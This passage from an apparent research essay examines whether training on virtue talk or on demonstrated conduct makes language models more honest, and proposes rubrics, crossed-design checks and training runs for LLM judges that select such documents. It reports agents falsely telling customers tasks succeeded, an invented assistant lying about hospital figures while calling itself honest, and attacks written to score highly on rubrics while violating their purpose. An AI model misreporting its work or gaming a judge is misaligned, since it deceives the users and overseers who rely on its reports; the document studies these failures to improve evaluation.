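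Wu and colleagues found that stating a belief in the prompt, sometimes along with examples, could reproduce most of the changes in behaviour. Han and colleagues had found little effect on behaviour when a prompt asked for an agreeable persona. Assertions in prompts therefore seem to change conduct in some cases and only self-reports in others. Wu and colleagues didn't study virtues, however, because reactions such as a sigh about a late bus aren't choices made under temptation. They also didn't test whether self-description works, since the reactions hardly ever name a belief.

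### Whether talk works, or reasons do

These results suggest that training on talk about virtue can improve a model's conduct. Advice to other people did more per token than thousands of examples of good conduct, essays about a constitution reduced blackmail, and descriptions preserved part of what worked examples had taught. If OpenAI's suggestion about salience is right, even stories about bad conduct can help. A developer who kept only the demonstrations in a corpus might therefore discard some of its most useful text, and a judge that scored virtue talk too highly would be making a fairly minor mistake.

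But "talk" is too broad a category. Nearly all the successful documents connect reasons to decisions. Tice and colleagues' texts say why the AI rejected the bad option, the advice works through a particular dilemma, and the constitution explains what Claude should do and how to weigh competing aims. None of these datasets consisted of praise. In the advice data, the general topic stayed the same and the quality of the answers made the difference between 19 and 1 per cent, so moral subject matter alone can't have been enough.

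The evidence therefore fits better with the view that models learn from reasons that bear on a choice, though the advice results show that the choice needn't be the assistant's own. An essay that explains why a hospital's reporting system should correct its March figures, and what to do when correcting them will mean losing a contract, could be worth having even though no one in it acts. A statement like "Our reporting assistant is honest to the core" gives no reasons and isn't about a decision.

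The idea that praise teaches nothing is still a conjecture. The descriptions in Baines and colleagues' experiment are the closest any of the training data comes to praise, and they still had some effect. But they were much more informative than a slogan because they referred to particular rules. Kutasov and colleagues also admit that any stories about kind and ethical AI might have worked, which could support the view that repeated praise gives a model a helpful general expectation of AI systems.

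It is also unknown whether praise does active harm. Wu and colleagues provide a hint of what mixing talk-only documents with demonstrations might do. When they replaced some of their training reactions with neutral ones, the effect became less specific to the intended belief, and even less specific when the replacements expressed a different belief. If brochures act like neutral text, they would merely dilute the demonstrations. The boast, in which an assistant lies about its figures and calls itself honest, is more likely to act like a competing example. No experiment has shown that praise teaches a model to claim honesty without practising it. Baines and colleagues' models kept professing the charter after their choices changed, but contrary fine-tuning caused that change.

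### The missing experiment

A decisive experiment would compare sets of documents that differ only in the feature being tested. A generator could follow the pattern of the five Ward 6 texts and write five versions of each scenario: a press release praising the assistant, a bare disclosure of the error, a disclosure with reasons, an essay giving the same reasons without anyone acting on them, and, as a control, a neutral account of how the hospital compiles its figures. It would do this for thousands of scenarios, keeping the topic the same within each set.

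Suppose m(A, R) is the rate of misbehaviour after training on documents with or without an act (A = 1 or 0) and with or without reasons (R = 1 or 0). Then

I = [m(1, 1) − m(1, 0)] − [m(0, 1) − m(0, 0)]

compares what reasons contribute beside an act with what they contribute alone. As an invented example, let the rate be 40 per cent after the neutral accounts, 30 after the essays, 30 after the bare disclosures and 10 after the explained ones. Reasons lower the rate by 20 points in the presence of an act and by 10 without one, so I is −10. If I were close to zero, reasons would help as much in an essay as in a disclosure. The press releases provide a separate comparison with the neutral accounts, and adding a sentence of praise to half of the disclosures would show whether praise helps when there is something to praise.

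Matching the two sets for length is difficult because an explained disclosure is longer than a bare one. If both sets have the same number of tokens, the explained set contains fewer acts. The researchers could instead pad the bare disclosures with details about the hospital, but then a smaller share of the text would concern conduct. That is one of the differences that may have spoiled Tice and colleagues' comparison with fiction. Running both versions would show how much the choice matters. The generator would also have to keep the assistant's action identical across the two sets, since Anthropic's instructions seem to have improved actions and reasons together.

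A second control should reverse the conduct, so that the assistant hides the missing ward. If these documents produced the same behaviour as the disclosures, as in most of OpenAI's chat tests, the topic would be causing the behaviour. The tests should have the models act in situations unlike those in the documents, and separately have them rate their own honesty. A model that had learned only to claim honesty would then rate itself highly but behave poorly.

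None of this requires pretraining a model from scratch. Tice and colleagues got a very large effect by adding 500 million tokens of synthetic documents during the last 1 per cent of training, after which the model chose the bad action in only 0.9 per cent of the original questions. That amount would be too large for this comparison, because two sets of documents that both brought misbehaviour close to zero would look equally good. The researchers would need to try several smaller amounts and repeat each run often enough to distinguish the effect of the documents from chance variation between runs.

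## Rubrics and checks that separate talk from conduct

Until someone runs that experiment, developers have to select documents without knowing which kinds teach a model most. They can at least find out which kinds they are selecting. The rubric is the cheapest thing to change, because a judge needs no retraining to follow a new prompt. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, treat the rubric as part of the measuring instrument. Adapted from chatbot answers to documents, their definition is

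M(x) = J(x; r)

where J is the judge, r is the rubric and x is the document. A new r gives a new instrument M, even if J stays the same. In their example, a rubric asks for answers that are "helpful, factual, and clear". A judge using it may reward a fluent answer that promises customers 60 days to return a product, although the shop's policy allows only 30.

### A weak criterion and a repaired one

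A developer might begin with this criterion: "Score the document from 0 to 10 for how well it portrays honest AI." An essay on honesty, a slogan and a record of an honest act could all count as portraying honest AI. A repaired rubric asks for four separate results:

- Topic (yes or no). Does the document concern whether an AI system tells the truth?
- Claims (none, assertion or self-description). Quote any statement that an AI system is honest, and record whether the system makes it about itself. Such a statement is not evidence of conduct.
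- Conduct (−2, 0, 1 or 2). Quote the situation, the tempting alternative, the choice and its cost. If the text only implies one of these, quote the passage that implies it. Give 2 if the system acts honestly despite a temptation, 1 if it acts honestly with no evident temptation, 0 if the text shows no choice, and −2 if the system acts dishonestly. A larger cost earns no extra points.
- Reasons (0, 1 or 2). Quote any reason for choosing one way or the other. Give 2 if it concerns the particular decision, 1 if it states a general principle, and 0 if there is none. "Because I am honest" is a claim, not a reason.

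The table applies both versions to the five texts about the missing hospital ward. The marks are illustrative and don't come from a real judge.

| Text | Weak criterion | Topic | Claims | Conduct | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay | 6 | yes | none | 0 | 1 |
| Press release | 7 | yes | assertion | 0 | 0 |
| Boast | 5 | yes | self-description | −2 | 0 |
| Disclosure | 6 | yes | none | 2 | 0 |
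| Explained disclosure | 7 | yes | none | 2 | 2 |

Under the weak criterion, the press release ties for first place, and the lying assistant scores only one point below the one that owns up. The repaired rubric gives each text different results. For the disclosure, the judge can quote "Nobody else had noticed" for the situation, "I left out Ward 6" for the choice and "She gave the work back to the clerks" for what the assistant lost by it. The first quotation implies the tempting alternative, which was to keep quiet, but the text never states it. In the explained version, the assistant does state it: "I could have put this right quietly in April."

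The developer shouldn't add the four results together, because praise could then make up for missing conduct again. One possible rule is to keep a document if it scores 2 for conduct, or if it scores 2 for reasons and its conduct score isn't negative. The second condition admits text like Anthropic's advice on users' dilemmas, which improved a model's behaviour even though the assistant in it faced no temptation. The short essay would fail, but a longer one that worked through what the system should do when its contract is at stake could pass.

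Roy and colleagues list seven standard repairs, including several of these changes. For example, they split "Response is helpful, accurate, and safe" into three criteria. If a criterion rewards expertise, they add a note that listing technical terms without applying them doesn't count. They also limit each revised criterion to 150 words and two such notes, which keeps a rubric from becoming a long list of exceptions.

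### Tests of rewritten rubrics

Roy and colleagues tested their repairs by attacking the rubrics. For each criterion, one language model wrote 500 responses intended to score highly while violating the criterion's purpose. A second model scored them from 0 to 10, and a third checked whether those that scored 7 or more really were exploits. The repairs reduced the share of successful attacks from 46.4 to 36.0 per cent with almost no loss of agreement between judges, and to 29.9 per cent when the researchers accepted a larger loss.

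The exact rates depend on the model that did the checking. Three people reviewed 42 high-scoring responses, and a majority confirmed 16 of the 22 that the model had flagged as exploits. The same model checked the attacks before and after the repairs, so the drop between the two rates is probably more reliable than either rate. But the rubrics covered the general quality of chatbot answers, and Roy and colleagues say they did not design the method for safety rules that should override people's preferences.

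They also found that their original, concrete rubrics were easier to exploit than two competing sets, one vaguer and the other so narrow that its criteria rarely applied. An attacker can see from a precise criterion what to imitate. If it requires evidence for every claim, for example, the attacker can add citations and technical vocabulary that support nothing. A document generator trained against the conduct criterion could similarly learn to end every story with "It could have lied and kept its contract, but it told the truth." A grader could quote that sentence under every heading, but a thousand documents built around it would show very little about honest conduct.

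*Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that give AI agents credit for claiming success. The method, RubricForge, starts from a generic rubric. A language model reads cases the judge got wrong, together with the true outcomes, and revises the rubric to fit them. After several rounds, the researchers keep the version that agrees best with the true outcomes on a separate set of cases. In one test, the agents handled simulated customer-service requests, and a program determined the true outcome by checking the database afterwards.

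Of the 62 records in the test set, 52 were failures. The judge passed nine of these failures with the generic rubric and six with the evolved one, a reduction of a third, although the paper describes it as about half. The two rubrics gave different verdicts on only those three records, too few for a statistically significant difference. In a second test on online shopping, the judge passed 23 of 47 failures with the generic rubric and 22 with the evolved one.

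The three cases are more persuasive than the numbers. In one, the booking system rejected the payment, but the agent told the customer that the reservation had gone through. In another, the agent explained how much some downgrades would save but never made them. These agents claimed to have done things they hadn't, much as the boasting assistant claimed its figures were complete. With the generic rubric, the judge passed all three with scores of at least 0.85 out of 1, but it caught them when a rubric directed it to the record of events.

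The evolved rubric didn't help the judge recognise success. Under both rubrics, the judge failed eight of the ten records that were real successes. Eight records passed under the evolved rubric, but only two of them were real successes. Quinn and colleagues argue that wrongly failing a good record only leads to a retry. Such mistakes matter more in document selection, where demonstrations may be rare. A judge that missed them at the same rate would discard 8,000 of the 10,000 demonstrations in the invented corpus. Quinn and colleagues used one 7-billion-parameter model as both agent and judge, and a stronger judge might miss fewer.

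### Separate codes for actions and reasons

The repaired rubric assumes that a judge can score what an agent does separately from the reasons it gives. Judges did this for 12 language models in *CONTEXTADAPT* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2026). The paper's 107 scenarios involve honesty, autonomy and confidentiality in medicine, law, finance and national security. In one, a patient asks a doctor whether an operation will affect their return to a physically demanding job, and the truthful answer is much worse than the patient hopes. Each model answered every scenario ten times. Three judges compared the recommended action with professional standards and separately classified the justification.

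On average, the models' actions, which were only statements of what they would do, scored 95.9 per cent for agreement with the standards. But only 46.1 per cent of their justifications invoked the relevant professional rules, with a range from 25.6 per cent for Gemma 2 27B to 76.9 per cent for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Most of the other justifications appealed to a general value or to ordinary moral intuition. A single score for "professional honesty" would have hidden this difference between actions and justifications. Leaving out the rules needn't be a fault, since a doctor who answers truthfully out of respect for the patient has a good reason without citing a code of conduct.

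The judges classified actions more consistently than reasons. In the main test, any two of them agreed on 91 to 95 per cent of actions but only 56 to 69 per cent of justifications. Nearly all the actions were correct, which makes agreement by chance more likely, so the true difference is smaller than it looks. Even so, one judge found the correct professional justification in 28.9 per cent of answers and another in 50.6 per cent. A developer should therefore expect the reasons score to be noisier than the conduct score, and be careful about rejecting documents based on it.

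The same study bears on the objection that a conduct rubric will favour melodrama, because a judge that has to quote a temptation and a sacrifice will find them most easily in stories about blackmail or imminent shutdown. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi wrote low-stakes and high-stakes versions of some scenarios, with the same professional duty in both. Llama 3.1 70B gave the appropriate answer to the high-stakes questions about medical honesty every time, but scored only 8.8 per cent on the low-stakes ones. Across all models and values, the average was 93.7 per cent at high stakes and 83.4 per cent at low stakes. Honesty about grave matters evidently doesn't guarantee honesty about small ones, so a collection made up of dramatic confessions could fail to cover everyday honesty.

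Giving no extra points for a larger sacrifice removes part of the incentive. The developer can also have the judge record the stakes in each document, then reserve a fixed share of the selection for documents about ordinary situations, such as a miscounted box or a late reply that the assistant could have blamed on someone else.

On medical confidentiality, by contrast, ten of the 12 models did worse at high stakes, and Gemma 3 27B fell from 92.5 to 30.0 per cent. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi suggest that models become more likely to disclose information as a matter seems more serious, whether or not they should. A judge that treated every disclosure as honest would therefore reward a doctor who betrays a patient's confidence. The conduct criterion needs another sentence: "Telling someone information they have no right to is not honest conduct."

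### When the judge has to quote

Some honest conduct leaves little evidence in the text for a judge to quote. A scientist may write "we found no effect" when a more flattering analysis was available, but the paper won't mention the analysis she declined to run. An assistant may answer "probably" when "certainly" would have pleased the user. A strict judge will give such texts a 0 or a 1, and a lenient one may imagine a temptation in almost any text. It would help to add an "unclear" label and have people read a sample of the documents that receive it. If many of them turn out to demonstrate virtue, the rubric is too strict.

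The judge can also invent evidence. A program can catch the simplest cases by searching the document for each quotation and sending the document back for rescoring if the words aren't there. But the program can't check whether a genuine quotation supports the score. In the case of the rejected payment, RubricForge's judge correctly failed the agent, but the first criterion it cited was about verifying the customer's identity, which was the wrong problem, or at least not the main one. A person should therefore check a sample of documents to see whether each passage quoted as a choice really is one, and whether the quoted downside falls on the agent that made the choice.

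Having the judge quote from the document before scoring it may not be the safest order. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used judges to train small models on medical and scientific questions, and varied whether the judge wrote its critique before or after its verdict. Putting the verdict first produced the best or equal-best trained model in 12 of 16 comparisons, including all eight with the weaker judge. The researchers suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and then base its verdict on it.

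A quotation is more constrained than a critique, so the result may not carry over. Putting the verdict first also made the judges accept more answers, both those that met a criterion and those that didn't. A developer worried about brochures might reasonably decide against it for that reason. Both orders are easy to test with the checks below.

### Deleting the virtue words

A developer can measure how much a score depends on virtue words by deleting them and having the judge score the text again. This might reduce the press release to "Hospitals rely on our reporting assistant." As a control, the developer deletes about the same number of other words, which might leave "Our assistant is honest to the core. It puts the truth first." Suppose the judge gives the original and the control a 7 under the weak criterion, and the version without virtue words a 2. The virtue words then account for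 five of the original's seven points.

Such a drop isn't necessarily a mistake by the judge, because the weak criterion can be read as a question about the document's topic. The conduct score should stay the same, however, so the check measures whether praise changes it.

A simple word list isn't enough for removing virtue words, because it would miss "puts the truth first" and would damage a confession such as "I was not honest about the March figure", where the virtue word is part of the honest act. People have to confirm that each edit has left the described conduct unchanged. Roy and colleagues mention a related test in AgentEval, an earlier method for writing rubrics. AgentEval deletes sentences at random and uses the results to discard criteria. Deleting virtue words shows whether a criterion responds to praise, rather than to damage of any sort, as random deletion does.

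### Crossing conduct with talk

A judge that gives every document the same score would pass the deletion check, so the developer also has to change the conduct. The crossed design does both by using four versions of each scenario, in which the agent behaves well or badly and the text does or doesn't contain virtue talk. In the Ward 6 scenario, the assistant either reports the missing ward or says that the figures are complete, and the text either calls the assistant honest or includes a neutral sentence of similar length. The judge scores each version without seeing the others.

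Suppose the mean scores under the weak criterion are as follows. The figures are invented.

| | No virtue talk | Virtue talk |
|---|---|---|
| Good conduct | 6 | 9 |
| Bad conduct | 2 | 5 |

The effect of conduct is the average difference between the rows:

[(6 − 2) + (9 − 5)] / 2 = 4

The effect of talk is the average difference between the columns:

[(9 − 6) + (5 − 2)] / 2 = 3

Good conduct adds 4 points to the judge's score and talk about virtue adds 3, so talk has three quarters as much effect as conduct. An honest assistant that says nothing about its honesty scores 6, while a liar that praises itself scores 5. If talk added 5 points, the liar would score 7 and rank above the honest assistant. In the repaired conduct score, talk should have close to no effect and conduct a large one.

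In this example, talk adds 3 points whether the conduct is good or bad. A judge might instead give bad conduct 2 with or without talk, but still give good conduct 6 without talk and 9 with it. The average effect of talk would then be 1.5 points, even though talk adds nothing to bad conduct and 3 points to good conduct. Such a judge ignores the boast but still gives a bonus to honest agents that someone praises. That would be a smaller problem, because only real demonstrations would get the bonus.

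The four versions leave out the most common kind of brochure, which shows no conduct. A third row, for texts in which nobody faces a choice, would cover it. Suppose those texts scored 4 without talk and 7 with it. The press release would then score higher than the plain disclosure, which scores 6, even though every liar scored below the honest assistant with the same amount of talk. A developer who tested only good and bad conduct wouldn't discover this.

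The check needs enough scenarios to measure the effect of talk precisely. If the effect varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 2 points, the average over 100 scenarios has a standard error of 2/√100 = 0.2. The margin of error is then about 0.4 points either way, which is small enough to distinguish an effect of 3 points from zero. The scenarios should come from several kinds of text, including edited versions of real documents, since a judge may handle fiction well and company websites badly. Running the check before and after adding definitions of claims and conduct to the prompt would show whether the definitions help, as clearer instructions helped GPT-4 with counterspeech.

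Researchers don't appear to have published results from using either check on alignment content. The crossed design is standard, so the hard part is writing versions that differ only as intended, as Chen and colleagues found with their edits to scientific claims.

### Agreement between judges

Agreement among several judges isn't enough reason for a developer to trust a rubric and skip these checks, because the judges may all be reacting to the same words rather than to what the agent did. Roy and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On one collection of human preferences, two sets of rubrics produced almost the same agreement, 0.805 and 0.811, but attacks succeeded 68.7 per cent of the time against the first set and 29.5 per cent against the second. Averaged over all the collections, the rubrics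 with the lowest agreement were also the hardest to exploit.

A majority vote has the same weakness. In one group of national-security scenarios, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's panel found that appropriate behaviour fell by 78.3 points between high and low stakes. One of the three judges, scoring alone, found practically no difference (75.0 against 75.6 per cent). The majority result matched the other two judges, but someone has to read the answers to establish whether they were right. The researchers treat the finding as only an illustration.

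Agreement becomes good evidence only once the crossed design has shown that the judges respond to conduct and ignore talk.

### The cost of separate scores

Producing four results takes more computation than producing one, especially if the developer calls the judge separately for each. Scoring 100,000 documents would then take 400,000 calls instead of 100,000, and each call would include the whole document. The judge can return all four results in one call, but an early result may then influence the later ones. The developer can reduce the computation by asking about topic first and scoring conduct only for documents that pass. In the invented corpus of one million documents, 60,000 are either demonstrations or talk-only, so an accurate first stage would remove 94 per cent of the documents before conduct scoring. The first stage has to be lenient and can't rely on virtue words, or it will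 reject the warehouse log.

Separate scoring also doesn't guarantee better verdicts. Roy and colleagues compared judges that scored each criterion before choosing the better of two answers with judges that read the whole rubric and then chose. With their original rubrics, scoring each criterion lowered agreement with human preferences by 0.6 to 1.9 percentage points for all three judges. With rubrics chosen to fit those preferences, it raised agreement for two judges and made no difference for the third. The chosen rubrics did little for judges that picked an answer without scoring each criterion. DeepSeek-V3 agreed with people 68.6 per cent of the time with them and 67.8 per cent with no rubric. The case for separate scores therefore rests on the errors they might expose, and the developer has to use the crossed design to confirm that they expose them.

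### A small training run

Even if a judge separates talk from conduct perfectly, its scores don't establish what a model will learn from the documents selected. Zhang, Li and colleagues found that more accurate judgments didn't always produce better models. They compared judges that answered true or false for each criterion with judges that gave a rating from 0 to 10. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings were less accurate in all four settings, measured against the majority verdict of three stronger models. Yet the models trained on those ratings did better in seven of eight comparisons, probably because ratings distinguish between answers that a true-or-false verdict treats as equal and so provide a more detailed training signal.

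Many of the differences were small, and another language model graded the final answers. The researchers also used the scores as rewards, whereas a developer of alignment content uses scores to choose text. Choosing text with a more accurate conduct score could still produce a worse collection, for instance one that has only one kind of story or leaves out useful essays.

The last check is therefore to train models on the selected documents and test them. The developer can continue training three copies of a small model on the same number of tokens each. One copy gets documents chosen with the weak criterion, another gets documents chosen with the repaired rubric, and the third gets a random sample from the same pool. The developer can then give each copy the tests proposed earlier for comparing the five kinds of document, at both high and low stakes. If a judge scores these tests, it must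 first pass the crossed check. Otherwise, the same bias that affected the choice of documents could also make the resulting model look honest.

Finding no difference would be hard to interpret, because a small model may not learn what a larger one would from the same stories. The developer should repeat each run and hold back some test situations until it has chosen a rubric.
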